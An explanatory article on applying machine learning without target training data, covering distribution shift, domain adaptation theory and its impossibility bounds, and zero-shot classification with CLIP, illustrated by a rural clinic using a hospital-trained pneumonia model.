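# Applying machine learning where no training data exists

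## What it means to have no training data

In machine learning, a computer works out a rule from examples instead of following one written by a person. In the most common form, supervised learning, each example pairs an input with the correct answer, called a label. For a program that reads chest X-rays, the input is the image and the label is the diagnosis that doctors eventually confirmed. The model contains adjustable numbers, often millions of them. During training, the program runs each image through the model, compares the output with the label, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error, usually going through all the examples many times. The developers set aside some labelled examples before training, then count the model's mistakes on them afterwards to estimate how well it will do in use.

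The estimate depends on an assumption that is easy to miss, namely that the cases met in use will resemble the cases in the training set. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, calls this a contract and adds that deployment often breaks it. Call the old setting P, the new one Q, and the average error of a model f in each of them R. Then

R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + Δ(f)

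where Δ is the price of moving. The examples that the developers set aside came from P, so they measure the first term and are silent on Δ. Ten times as many examples from P would pin down the first term more precisely and leave Δ just as unknown.

Suppose a company trains a model at several large city hospitals to estimate, from a chest X-ray and a few measurements, the probability that a patient has pneumonia. The hospitals are the source environment, where the training data came from. The target environment is a rural clinic that opens next month and would like to use the model. It will have one nurse, a portable X-ray machine and no past records, so nobody can train a model on its patients or even count a model's mistakes on them. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, point out that hospital patients are typically sicker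 than patients in primary care and have often been referred by a general practitioner. A model trained on hospital patients may therefore be miscalibrated at the clinic. Of the patients it gives a 70% chance of pneumonia, far fewer than 70% may have it.

### The ladder of scarcity

People use "no data" to describe situations that have little in common, so it helps to sort them by what is still available, roughly from most to least.

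In the mildest case, **a few labelled examples** exist. Astronomers face this when a rare class of object has only a handful of confirmed members. *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (Zhao and Ting, 2026) uses this case to explain few-shot learning, which means learning a task from a handful of labels.

A less extreme case has **plenty of inputs but few or no labels**. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory will catalogue tens of billions of sources, and the Euclid space telescope will image more than a billion galaxies. Only a small and often biased fraction of these objects have trustworthy labels, because labelling takes human effort or a more expensive measurement. The unlabelled images show which objects look alike, but not what the objects are.

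Below that, there may be **only a written description** of the answers wanted. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), a guide for political scientists, compares language models that sorted attacks by type without any labelled examples against smaller models trained on labelled ones. It scores them by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. On bombings, Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.95 without examples, against 0.96 for the best trained model. On the category "Unknown", the models without examples scored between 0.03 and 0.09, and the trained ones 0.61 and 0.65. "Bombing" means roughly the same thing in the dataset as elsewhere, but "Unknown" meant whatever the human coders habitually used it for, which only their past decisions could convey. A clinic's "Refer to hospital" category is similar, since it depends on local conditions such as how bad the road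 is.

Other fields have **only a simulator**. Cosmologists have one universe to observe, so they often train and check their models on simulated ones, as Zhao and Ting explain. They can generate as many labelled examples as their computing budget allows, but every example reflects the simulator's assumptions about physics, noise and instruments.

Sometimes the only resource is **the chance to act and observe**. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, in which players must find out by trial what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it had chosen to keep, and 99.9% when the software around it also preserved its internal reasoning between requests. In the second set-up, run at maximum effort, it needed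 fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. Current models can therefore learn an unfamiliar environment by exploring it, at least where the rules are fixed and, unlike in the clinic, a wrong move harms nobody.

In the most extreme case, there is no training data at all. The clearest example is a disease nobody has recognised yet, because no record can carry its label. Butler and colleagues note that COVID-19 had no diagnosis code in the international classification until April 2020, and earlier cases were recorded as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. A model trained on those records would have learned the wrong diagnosis for COVID-19, even though the records were genuine.

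The day before it opens, the clinic has no data of its own, though its staff can describe in writing which machine they have and who lives nearby. From the first morning, it collects unlabeled images. Labels arrive weeks later, and only for patients whose diagnosis somebody confirms and reports back. A single place can therefore move through several levels of data availability in a season, and the methods it can use depend on the date.

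### Distribution shift

To say how the clinic might differ from the hospitals, write x for the input (the image and measurements) and y for the correct answer (pneumonia or not). The joint probability P(x, y) states how often each combination of input and answer occurs. Distribution shift means that this joint probability differs between source and target. One can split it in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

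P(x) is how common each input is, P(y) is how common each answer is, P(y | x) is how likely each answer is for a given input, and P(x | y) is how common each input is among cases with a given answer. The standard forms of distribution shift differ in which of these change and which stay the same. The numbers that follow are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

**The inputs change.** In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. Suppose the model errs on 5% of patients over 60 and on 20% of younger ones, because the hospitals' training data included few young patients. If 80% of hospital patients are over 60, the overall error there is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%. If only 30% of the clinic's patients are over 60, the error there is 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 20% = 15.5%. The error rate nearly doubles even though any given X-ray means the same as before. This is the mildest kind of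 shift, since the hospitals could fix much of the problem themselves by collecting data from more young patients.

**The answer frequencies change.** In label shift, P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same. Suppose a certain shadow shows up on the X-rays of 90% of people with pneumonia and 10% of people without it, at both the hospitals and the clinic. Of 1,000 people X-rayed at the hospitals, 500 have pneumonia. The shadow appears in 450 of them and in 50 of the others, so a person with the shadow has a 90% chance of having pneumonia. At the clinic, only 50 in 1,000 have pneumonia. The shadow appears in 45 of them and in 95 of the others, so the chance is only 32%. If the model still uses 90% at the clinic, many people without pneumonia will be sent on a long drive.

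*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes the remedy as reweighting or recalibrating the model for the new frequencies. The clinic can estimate those without any labels. It sees shadows on 14% of its images, and if shadows still appear in 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, the disease rate must be 5%.

**The relation between them changes.** In concept shift, P(y | x) changes. Suppose that 500 of the clinic's 1,000 images show the shadow, the same share as at the hospitals, but many villagers have old lung scars that look identical, and only 160 of the 500 have pneumonia. A shadow again means pneumonia 32% of the time, but this time the change can't be detected from the inputs. Someone who applied the calculation from the previous paragraph would see shadows on 50% of images, conclude that half the patients were sick, as at the hospitals, and leave the model alone.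 *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* ranks concept shift as the most severe form of shift, and this example helps show why. Concept shift can also happen when the patients stay the same. When doctors replaced the Sepsis-2 criteria with Sepsis-3, the definition of sepsis moved from signs of inflammation to signs of failing organs, so the same bedside readings could get a different label.

Real cases rarely take only one of these forms. Butler and colleagues hold that in healthcare several parts of the distribution usually change together, and they list a change in P(x | y) as a separate type, as when a different scanner renders the same illness differently. Their larger criticism is that these definitions describe how the data changed but not why. In their hypothetical example, a model that predicts sepsis works at one hospital and fails at the next. The investigators see that the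 inputs are distributed differently and apply the usual correction, which gives more weight to training cases that resemble the new ones. This barely helps, because the two hospitals use different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient. The investigators needed to recalibrate the measurements instead.

The corrections for shift also differ in the data they require. Domain adaptation adjusts a model using samples from the target environment, while domain generalization aims to produce a model that will work there without them. A clinic that has not yet opened has no samples, so it can use only domain generalization, and the results for that approach are not encouraging. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) cites a comparison on eICU, a collection of intensive-care records from many hospitals, in which several leading methods did not improve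 predictions of deaths across hospitals.

### Foundation models and the word "zero-shot"

A statistician would have understood everything so far decades ago, but the models available have changed. Developers train a foundation model once, on broad data, and people then use it for many tasks. This first stage, before any adjustment to a particular task, is called pretraining. It mostly doesn't need human labels, because the labels can come from the data itself. For example, a model can be trained to predict the hidden next word of a sentence, with that word serving as the label.

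Zhao and Ting define "foundation model" more strictly than most. In their view, a large network trained on a lot of data with a self-supervised objective (predicting hidden parts of the data) counts as one only if what it has learned stays useful when the task, instrument or population changes. By that standard, they find clear demonstrations comparatively rare in astronomy.

"Zero-shot" describes using a model on something for which it had no training examples. The term originally applied to classes. For example, a classifier trained on horses but not zebras might still recognize a zebra, given a description of zebras as striped horses. The goal later shifted to whole tasks that the model had not trained on. *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction* (2025) dates this shift to 2021, when OpenAI's CLIP models, which learn by matching images to captions, raised zero-shot accuracy on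 the ImageNet photo collection from 11.5% to 76.2%.

When a model is said to work without training data, it matters exactly what was unseen. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a model on 868 hours of video recorded from the viewpoint of 34 young children. The model learned only to predict one frame from an earlier one plus a few revealed patches. The researchers then gave it pairs of views of a scene, as from a left and a right eye, and used its estimates of how far each point shifted to judge which of two points was farther away. These judgments were correct more than 90% of the time. The task was unseen because the model had been given no depth labels, but it had already seen objects, surfaces and movement in the videos. A report that a diagnostic model works "zero-shot" could likewise mean that it never trained on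 a certain disease, question or hospital, and only the last would be much evidence of how it would perform in the clinic.

### Any task, or any place

McDermott, Pollet and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding and Building "Any-task inference" Capable Foundation Models*, distinguish two of these meanings. They define any-task inference as the ability to take a data sample and a task and return probabilities for the answer, with no further training. One of their examples is a model that continues a patient's medical record into many simulated futures. To estimate the chance that the patient will be back in hospital within 30 days, one counts the futures in which that happens, and one can count again for 7 days. The model can answer an unlimited number of new questions this way while every patient still comes from the hospital that supplied the training data. McDermott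 and colleagues state explicitly that a model can have this ability without solving distribution shift.

The pneumonia model is the opposite case. Its task hasn't changed, but the clinic wants to use it on patients unlike those it was trained on. Showing that a model can answer forty kinds of question about city patients is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work on village patients.

Even on familiar data, the definition requires only that the model return an answer for every task, so a model that was terrible at all of them would still qualify. The best possible foundation model also cannot beat the best possible model built for one task alone, so its advantage has to lie elsewhere, for instance in how much data each new task needs. The instruction must also specify the task fully. If it is just "predict readmission", a patient who returns on day 20 counts as readmitted within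 30 days but not within 7, and even the best model cannot determine which period was meant.

### Five views

The clinic's patients may not resemble the hospitals', so anyone who uses the model there is assuming some link between the two places. One view is that broad pretraining supplies the link, because a model trained on enough of the world's text and images will have learned patterns that also hold in the village. A more sceptical view is that the model will do well only to the extent that its training data already contained cases like the clinic's. A third is that people can build the link from simulators, physics and written medical knowledge. A fourth is that the system should learn from the clinic's own patients as they come in. A fifth is that, instead of assuming a link, someone must measure the model's errors on labelled cases from the clinic before anyone relies on it.

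## What can and cannot be guaranteed in an unseen environment

Four of these views must assume a link between the hospitals and the clinic, because no method can guarantee anything about a new environment without assuming something about how it relates to the old ones. A small invented example can prove this.

### Same inputs, opposite answers

Suppose a hospital trains a model to read photographs of a test strip that turns blue if the patient has an infection and stays white otherwise. Half the patients are infected, and the model learns to read the strips without error. A rural clinic adopts the model but buys its strips from another manufacturer, whose strips turn blue if the patient is healthy and stay white otherwise. Half of the clinic's patients are also infected, so its photographs look exactly like the hospital's, half blue and half white, but the model is wrong about every patient.

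Collecting more unlabelled photographs wouldn't help. If another clinic bought the hospital's brand, a method that learns from the hospital's labelled photographs and a clinic's unlabelled ones would get the same data at either clinic, so it would produce the same model for both. Each of the model's answers would be right at one clinic and wrong at the other, so its error rates at the two clinics would add up to 100%, and at one of them the rate would be at least 50%. This holds for every method, however much computing power it has. Looking for unfamiliar inputs wouldn't help either, since none of the photographs is unfamiliar.

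One confirmed diagnosis would settle the question, but only because we assumed there are just two kinds of strip. That is an assumption about how the clinic relates to the hospital.

Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning*, built the same situation out of clusters of points on a plane and proved a general lower bound on the target error. The target error is at least the rate at which the correct answers in the two places disagree, minus both the source error and the distance between the two input distributions. For the strips, this bound is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, so the model must get every target answer wrong. As developers reduce the source error and make the inputs match, the target error approaches the rate of disagreement, which they cannot measure without target labels.

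### The Ben-David bound

There is also a ceiling. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the bound on which much later work builds. The developers pick a model from some set H of possible rules, for example all the settings of a neural network's adjustable numbers. In the notation of the previous section, every rule f in H then satisfies

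R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

so the price of moving, Δ, is at most ½ d(P, Q) + λ. The terms are as follows.

- R_P(f) is the source error, which the hospitals can measure.
- d(P, Q) is the divergence between the inputs. Take two rules in H and find how often they disagree at the hospitals and how often at the clinic. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two frequencies that any pair of rules produces.
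- λ is the smallest total of source error and target error that any single rule in H achieves.

To prove the bound, let h* be the rule that achieves λ. At the clinic, f's error rate is at most h*'s error rate plus the rate at which f and h* disagree. That disagreement rate is at most ½ d(P, Q) higher than at the hospitals. At the hospitals, f and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens at most R_P(f) + R_P(h*) of the time. Adding these up gives the bound.

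For the test strips, let H contain four rules: "blue means infected", "blue means healthy", "everyone is infected" and "nobody is infected". The model uses "blue means infected", so its source error is 0. The photographs are the same in both places, so any two rules disagree equally often in both, and the divergence is 0. "Blue means infected" has an error of 0 in the source and 1 in the target, "blue means healthy" has the reverse, and the other two rules have an error of ½ in each. Every rule's errors add up to 1, so λ = 1. The bound is therefore 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, which is correct but useless because an error rate can never exceed 1.

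The divergence can be estimated from unlabelled data alone, by training a classifier to tell which of the two places each image came from. If the best classifier of the relevant kind mistakes 40% of the hospital images for clinic images, and the same share of clinic images for hospital images, the divergence is 2 × (1 − 0.4 − 0.4) = 0.4, which adds 0.2 to the bound. Working from samples also adds a margin for sampling error, which depends on the complexity of H. This is usually measured by the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the rules in H can label in every possible way. With a VC dimension of 100, a million unlabelled images from each place and 95% confidence, the margin is still about 0.22, so the guarantee is loose even under good conditions.

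λ is a different matter, because half of it is an error rate at the clinic. At the clinic with the hospital's brand of strip λ is 0, and at the other it is 1, although the available data are identical. Any procedure that estimated λ from those data would be badly wrong at one of them. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, mark most of the published bounds they list as containing some such term that nobody can estimate without target labels.

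### Stronger assumptions, and what they buy

Covariate shift is the usual candidate for a more natural assumption to replace λ. It means that any given input has the same answer in both places, which would exclude the misleading strips. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves that covariate shift cannot guarantee success for any algorithm that lacks target labels unless the inputs are also similar and some rule does well in both places.

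Redko and colleagues retell an example in which a measurement takes only odd values at the hospitals, where every patient is healthy, and only even values at the clinic, where every patient is sick. The allowed rules are cut-offs, which give one answer below some value and the other above it. If the values are closely spaced, such rules can barely separate the two sets of inputs, so the divergence is tiny. Covariate shift also holds, but only because no value occurs in both places. The best rule at the hospitals is "nobody is sick", which is wrong about almost everyone at the clinic.

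In the same paper, Ben David and Lu's group show that giving more weight to training cases that resemble the new ones is an unreliable correction. For some pairs of tasks with indistinguishable training data, this reweighting greatly improves the model on one task and badly damages it on the other.

Unlabelled data from the target can still be essential. Suppose patients with a very low or very high temperature are sick, those with a normal temperature are healthy, and the model may use only one cut-off. It can separate the normal patients from the cold ones or from the hot ones, but not from both. If a clinic sees only normal and cold patients, or only normal and hot ones, a perfect cut-off exists. The hospitals' data don't show which one it is, but a few unlabelled temperatures from the clinic would. *Domain adaptation* (2012), a conference paper on whether a larger sample can make up for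 a less suitable one, contains the general result that every learner needs some data from the target if the model has to come from a fixed set of rules.

Unfortunately, the number of unlabelled cases needed can be enormous. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, considered a task that looks almost too easy. Everyone at the clinic has the same answer, either all sick or all healthy, and the learner knows this. Each possible input has the same answer in both places and is at least half as common at the hospitals as at the clinic. A single label from the clinic would finish the job. Without one, to keep the error below ε with a chance of failure below δ, the number of hospital and clinic cases together must be at least

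√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) · N)

where N is the number of possible inputs. The square root has a simple source. Suppose half the inputs belong to sick people and half to healthy people, and the clinic sees only one half. An unlabelled clinic case is informative only if exactly the same input turns up, with its label, in the hospitals' data. Such matches become likely once the samples reach roughly the square root of the number of possibilities, which is also why a classroom of 23 people has an even chance of a shared birthday. With an allowed error of 0.1 and a failure chance of 0.05, inputs made of 20 yes-or-no measurements require about 860 cases. Inputs made of 100 such measurements require nearly a thousand trillion.

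Real patients with similar measurements usually have similar diagnoses, which can make a guarantee possible without any clinic data. Suppose each measurement runs from 0 to 1, patients with opposite diagnoses are always at least 0.1 apart, and every region of inputs is at least half as common at the hospitals as at the clinic. Redko and colleagues explain that copying the diagnosis of the most similar hospital patient then comes with a guarantee, given enough labelled hospital cases. For two measurements, with the same allowed error and failure chance, about 12 trillion cases satisfy their formula. Far fewer may be enough in practice, because the formula gives a sufficient number, not the minimum. But the number rises steeply with each extra measurement, and an X-ray has hundreds of thousands of pixels, each of which counts as a measurement.

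### Making the two places look alike

If developers cannot control λ, they can still try to reduce the divergence. A popular approach trains two networks against each other. The first turns each image into a list of numbers, called a representation, and the second uses it to predict whether the image came from the source or the target. The first network is trained to produce representations that prevent the second from distinguishing the two but still support correct answers at the source. If training succeeds, the source error and the divergence are both close to zero.

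*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows how alignment can go wrong. In its example, source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the correct answer is "yes" above −½. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the correct answer is "yes" below 1½. The rule "yes between −½ and 1½" is perfect for both, so λ = 0. Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input spreads both sets evenly between 0 and 1, which makes them indistinguishable. But the correct answer is now "yes" above ½ for the source and "yes" below ½ for the target, so every rule's error rates on the two sets add up to 1, as with the test strips. Alignment has raised λ from 0 to 1 and made a solvable problem impossible, but a developer without target labels would only have seen the divergence fall.

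They also proved a lower bound for cases in which the answers are not equally common in the two places. If f is a model built on a shared representation, then

R_P(f) + R_Q(f) ≥ ½ (D_answers − D_representation)²

whenever D_answers is at least as large as D_representation. Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. D_answers compares how common each answer is in the two places, and D_representation compares the representations.

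In the earlier example, 50% of the people X-rayed at the hospitals have pneumonia and 5% of those at the clinic do, so D_answers is about 0.45. With perfect alignment, D_representation is 0, so the two error rates must add up to at least 10%. Simple counting gives a higher minimum in this case. If the representations are equally distributed in both places, the model must diagnose pneumonia equally often in both. A model that is perfect at the hospitals diagnoses it in 50% of people there, and so also in 50% of people at the clinic. Only 5% of people at the clinic have it, so at least 45% get a wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound isn't always the tightest.

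Their experiments used three collections of handwritten or photographed digits, with different digit frequencies. In all four transfers they plotted, accuracy on the target rose quickly, within ten iterations, then slowly declined while accuracy on the source kept improving. Alignment therefore helped at first, but it is hard to know when to stop because detecting the decline requires labelled target data.

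### Learning from many hospitals

Developers often have data from several source environments and may hope that whatever works in all of them will work in the next. In 2019, Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization, a method based on this hope. It looks for a representation on which the same final rule is best in every source environment. Suppose one hospital uses a portable X-ray machine only for its sickest patients, while another uses it for everybody. Signs of the portable machine in an image then predict pneumonia at one hospital but not at the other, so the method should learn to ignore them.

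A method that compares hospitals seldom beats pooling all their data and training one model. *Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) cites theoretical work that identifies settings in which such methods cannot fundamentally improve on pooling, and experiments in which carefully tuned pooled training was highly competitive with specialised methods on standard benchmarks. This fits the disappointing results on intensive-care records mentioned earlier. Such a method can only use differences that exist among the hospitals, so if they all buy the same test strips, it cannot learn from their data that the brand matters.

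Dwork and colleagues then ask what can be guaranteed using data from many hospitals if nothing is assumed about the next place. Their motivating case is a rural population without data of its own. They start with k hospitals and a set of rules with VC dimension d. They assume only that some rule in the set has an error of at most α at all k hospitals, though that rule may be terrible at the clinic.

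Since an absolute guarantee is impossible, they set a competitive goal. Choose a tolerance β somewhat larger than α, and discard every rule whose error exceeds β at any hospital. The rules that remain form the strict benchmark. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned model's error must satisfy, in every possible new environment,

error of the model ≤ error of the worst rule in the benchmark + ε

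where ε is a small allowed slack. Competing with the worst rule seems unambitious, but the hospitals' data give no reason to prefer one remaining rule over another. If all the remaining rules do well at the clinic, the guarantee is strong. In the test-strip example the only remaining rule is wrong about everyone, and the guarantee permits an error of 100%.

Their first theorem gives the number of labelled hospital cases needed in the worst case, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors:

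β/(β − α)² · k · (d + log(1/δ))

With α = 0.05, β = 0.1, d = 100 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 4,100 cases per hospital, or 4.1 million for 1,000 hospitals. These figures are useful only for comparison because of the ignored factors. The total grows in proportion to the number of hospitals because each hospital may be the only one where certain bad rules fail. The learner must reject a rule that works at 999 hospitals but fails at one, so it needs enough cases from every hospital to detect such a failure.

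The second theorem concerns a relaxed benchmark, which also keeps rules that exceed the tolerance at up to a fraction γ of the hospitals. The factor k then becomes roughly 1/γ, provided γ is between 1/k and 1/4. If γ is 1%, the factor is 100, and the requirement is about 410,000 cases whether there are 1,000 hospitals or 10,000. The learner needs to detect only rules that fail at more than 1% of hospitals. Such a rule has a more than 1% chance of failing at any randomly chosen hospital, so a few hundred random choices will very probably include one where it fails, and the learner never needs to visit the rest.

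This relaxation weakens the guarantee, because a larger benchmark can contain a worse rule. If five of the 1,000 hospitals are rural, a rule that fails at all five has failed at only 0.5% of hospitals and stays in the benchmark. Ignoring a few hospitals is harmless if they are anomalies, such as hospitals with corrupted records, but dangerous if they are the only ones that resemble the target clinic.

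A third theorem asks whether a few labelled cases from the target would reduce the need for hospital data. In the worst case they don't, until their number reaches the order of

(d + log(1/δ))/ε²

With complexity d = 100, slack ε = 0.1 and failure chance δ = 0.05, the number of labelled local cases needed is (100 + 3)/0.01, or about 10,000, up to a constant. A clinic that confirms ten diagnoses a week would need about twenty years to collect them. With that many cases, it could train a model on its own patients without the hospitals' data. If some rule in the benchmark is known to be perfect at the clinic, the number needed falls to (d + log(1/δ))/ε, or about 1,000, again up to a constant.

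This number applies to choosing a good rule from a large set. Measuring the error of one finished model takes far fewer labelled cases. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 185 randomly chosen labelled cases are enough to estimate the error to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence.

Dwork and colleagues get a more useful guarantee by assuming that the known hospitals and the new one are random draws from the same population. Given enough known hospitals, a rule that does well at 99% of them will also do well at nearly 99% of new ones. This could reassure a health ministry that plans to install the model in hundreds of similar places, but it would reassure the clinic less, since nobody picked the known hospitals at random from a list that included rural clinics.

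### Are the worst cases too pessimistic?

The standard reply is that real environments, such as clinics, are not designed to make a model fail. Ben-David and colleagues expect the correct answers to differ little between source and target in practice. For example, people mostly agree on which emails are spam, and a word that is a noun in a newspaper is usually a noun in a novel. Dwork and colleagues describe their outlook as "distributional optimism", the belief that the environments already seen are informative about the others.

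The reply has some force, because an impossibility theorem shows that a bad environment exists, not that the clinic is one. Likewise, the error can be small even when a bound allows a large one. Results on ordinary tasks can also be much better than the worst case. When Ben-David and colleagues trained models to tell positive product reviews from negative ones, a well-chosen mixture of source and target labels worked better than either kind alone, even though a small number of target labels doesn't help in the worst case.

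But bad cases also arise without an adversary, as when a committee redefined sepsis or doctors recorded early COVID-19 cases as pneumonia. A good record of past transfers is evidence, but it comes from places that had labels for counting errors, and those places are likely to be better equipped than the clinic. How often new environments are favourable is an empirical question that the theorems leave open, though they do establish that unlabelled data alone cannot show whether a particular clinic is favourable.

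### What each view assumes

In terms of the bound, the view that broad pretraining supplies the link assumes that λ is small and that pretraining leads to a rule close to the one that works in both places. More varied data make this assumption more likely to hold by eliminating rules that work only locally, but only if the data vary in the respect that matters. A billion photographs of the hospital's brand of test strip would leave the model just as wrong about the other brand.

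People who think transfer depends on having already seen similar data rely on something like Ben-David and Urner's condition. It requires that the kinds of image common at the clinic are also reasonably common in the training data and have the same correct labels there. Unlabelled images from the clinic can help estimate how common each kind is there relative to the training data, though Redko and colleagues note that a useful estimate of these ratios can take prohibitively large samples. We still have to assume that the labels are the same.

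People who build the link from simulators and scientific knowledge assume that the clinic is among the environments they know how to describe. Dwork and colleagues list theoretical versions of this assumption. Some require the target to be a mixture of the known sources, and others require that a known set of transformations can produce it from them. An engineer who knows how a portable machine blurs an image can apply the same blur to the hospitals' images, but won't think to simulate a reversed test strip without knowing that one exists.

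A system that learns after it arrives can discover which inputs are common at the clinic, which would solve the temperature example. But λ must still be small, and stay small while the model changes. Wang and Mao (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, point out that an algorithm without target labels cannot minimise the mismatch in how answers depend on inputs. A common workaround is to let the source model label the new cases and then train on those labels, but they warn that wrong labels may make the model worse. At the clinic with the reversed strips, all of those labels would be wrong, so training on them would reinforce the error.

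## The view that broad pretraining carries over to new environments

Proponents of broad pretraining argue that a model trained on enough variety will seldom meet anything entirely new. No single hospital resembles the rural clinic, but in a large collection of hospitals, one will use a portable X-ray machine, another will treat many young farm workers, and a third will see old lung scars every day. If the model has learned how each of these affects an image, only their combination at the clinic is new to it.

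A hypothetical example shows why this view is attractive. Suppose places differ in ten respects, such as the machine, the patients' ages and the common local diseases, and each respect comes in ten varieties. There are then ten billion possible places, far too many to collect data from, but only 100 varieties. A model that learned the effect of each variety separately could handle all ten billion places after training on examples of those 100 varieties. For this to work, every variety has to appear in the training data, and the effects have to combine in a regular way. If a portable machine blurs an old scar until it looks exactly like pneumonia, learning the effects of blur and scars separately may not be enough.

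Neural networks can learn to handle new combinations of familiar inputs. Zhao and Ting describe an effect known as grokking in a small network that learns to add two whole numbers in clock arithmetic. (On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2; the experiments use a prime number of hours.) They train the network on some pairs and hold back the rest. At first it gets every training pair right but does no better than chance on the others, so it has only memorised the answers. If training continues long after this, accuracy on the held-back pairs can rise abruptly, and a general procedure takes shape in the network's weights while the memorised answers disappear.

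Every held-back pair was a new combination of numbers that had appeared in other pairs during training. If a number were missing from all the training pairs, the data would contain no information about where it belonged on the clock.

### How CLIP connects images to words

The best-known demonstration on real data is CLIP, which Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained in 2021 on 400 million images from the web and their accompanying text. One of CLIP's two networks turns an image into a list of numbers, u, and the other turns a caption into a list of the same length, v. Both lists are scaled so that multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results, written u · v, gives a similarity between −1 and 1.

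During training, the program takes a batch of N images with their N captions and sets a matching exercise. For image i, the model gives caption j the probability

p(j | i) = exp(u_i · v_j / τ) / Σ_k exp(u_i · v_k / τ)

where the sum runs over all the captions in the batch and τ is an adjustable number. The smaller τ is, the more strongly the model favours the most similar caption. Training then adjusts both networks to reduce the loss

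L = −(1/2N) Σ_i [log p(caption i | image i) + log p(image i | caption i)]

The second term reverses the task, so the model is given one caption and chooses among N images. The objective is called "contrastive" because the model learns to distinguish each true pair from the false ones in the batch. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

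To classify an image without labelled examples, the user writes the possible answers as captions and lets the model pick the closest. Suppose the clinic writes three descriptions, "a chest X-ray showing pneumonia", "a healthy chest X-ray" and "a chest X-ray showing a broken rib". Real lists have hundreds of entries, but two are enough for an illustration. Let the image be u = (0.8, 0.6) and the descriptions (0.6, 0.8), (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8). The similarities are

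- pneumonia: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96
- healthy: 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.80
- broken rib: 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0

With τ = 0.1, the formula gives probabilities of about 83%, 17% and almost zero, so the answer is pneumonia. If this had been a training batch with "pneumonia" as the true caption, the image would have contributed −log 0.83, or about 0.18, to the loss. If the true caption had been "healthy", it would have contributed 1.78, and training would have pulled the image towards that caption.

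The 83% comes from comparing three descriptions with one another and doesn't reflect how common pneumonia is at the clinic. If the patient has tuberculosis, all three descriptions are wrong, but one still gets the highest score. The wording also affects the result, so users often write several descriptions of each class and average the similarities. Radford and colleagues gained 3.5 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet by averaging across 80 phrasings.

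The better evidence for broad pretraining is that CLIP lost much less accuracy outside ImageNet than a model trained on ImageNet did. Radford and colleagues compared CLIP with ResNet-101, which was trained on ImageNet's labelled photos. Both scored 76.2% on ordinary ImageNet images. On sketches of the same kinds of object, ResNet-101 fell to 25.2% and CLIP to 60.2%. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects in odd positions and places, ResNet-101 scored 32.6% and CLIP 72.3%.

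In 2022, Fang and colleagues varied the ingredients of CLIP's training one at a time to find out what made it robust. They attributed the robustness mainly to the diversity of the training images. The contrastive objective and the use of captions instead of labels contributed little. This is what we would expect if the recombination argument is right.

CLIP also did badly on some easy tasks. It read handwritten digits with 88% accuracy, worse than a simple statistical model working directly on the pixels, and Radford and colleagues found almost nothing resembling those digits in its training images. They concluded that CLIP had done little to solve the underlying problem of brittle generalization and had mostly avoided it by training on so much data that few test images were unfamiliar. A later study investigated the same suspicion by looking at how often each concept appears in such data.

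### The cost of going through language

*A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction* analyses what a classifier like this can lose compared with one trained directly on labelled cases from the target. The direct classifier estimates P(pneumonia | image). The zero-shot one takes two steps, from the image to a caption and from the caption to an answer:

P(pneumonia | image) ≈ Σ P(caption | image) × P(pneumonia | caption)

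where the sum runs over possible captions. Pretraining supplies the first factor and the user's descriptions supply the second. If the caption contains everything in the image that bears on the diagnosis, and both factors are right for the target, the two steps give exactly the direct answer. Otherwise there is a gap, which the theory divides into three parts.

**Prompt bias** arises when the user's descriptions link captions to answers in a way that doesn't fit the target or the pretraining data. Suppose an X-ray has a 90% chance of getting the caption "shadow" and a 10% chance of getting "clear". At the hospitals from the first section, 90% of people with a shadow had pneumonia and 10% of people without one did, so the estimated risk of pneumonia is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82%. At the clinic with little pneumonia, the figures were 32% and 0.6%, so the estimated risk is about 29%. Descriptions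 based on the hospitals' figures would therefore nearly triple the estimated risk at the clinic. The attack category "Unknown", on which language models scored poorly, is a similar case.

**Residual dependence** is information about the answer that is in the image but not in the caption. Suppose old scars have slightly sharper edges than pneumonia, and people who write captions never mention edges. A classifier trained on labelled X-rays could learn to use this difference, but one that relies on captions can't.

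**Estimation error** comes from having a limited number of pretraining examples and descriptions. Collecting more data of the same kind reduces this part of the error but does not change the other two.

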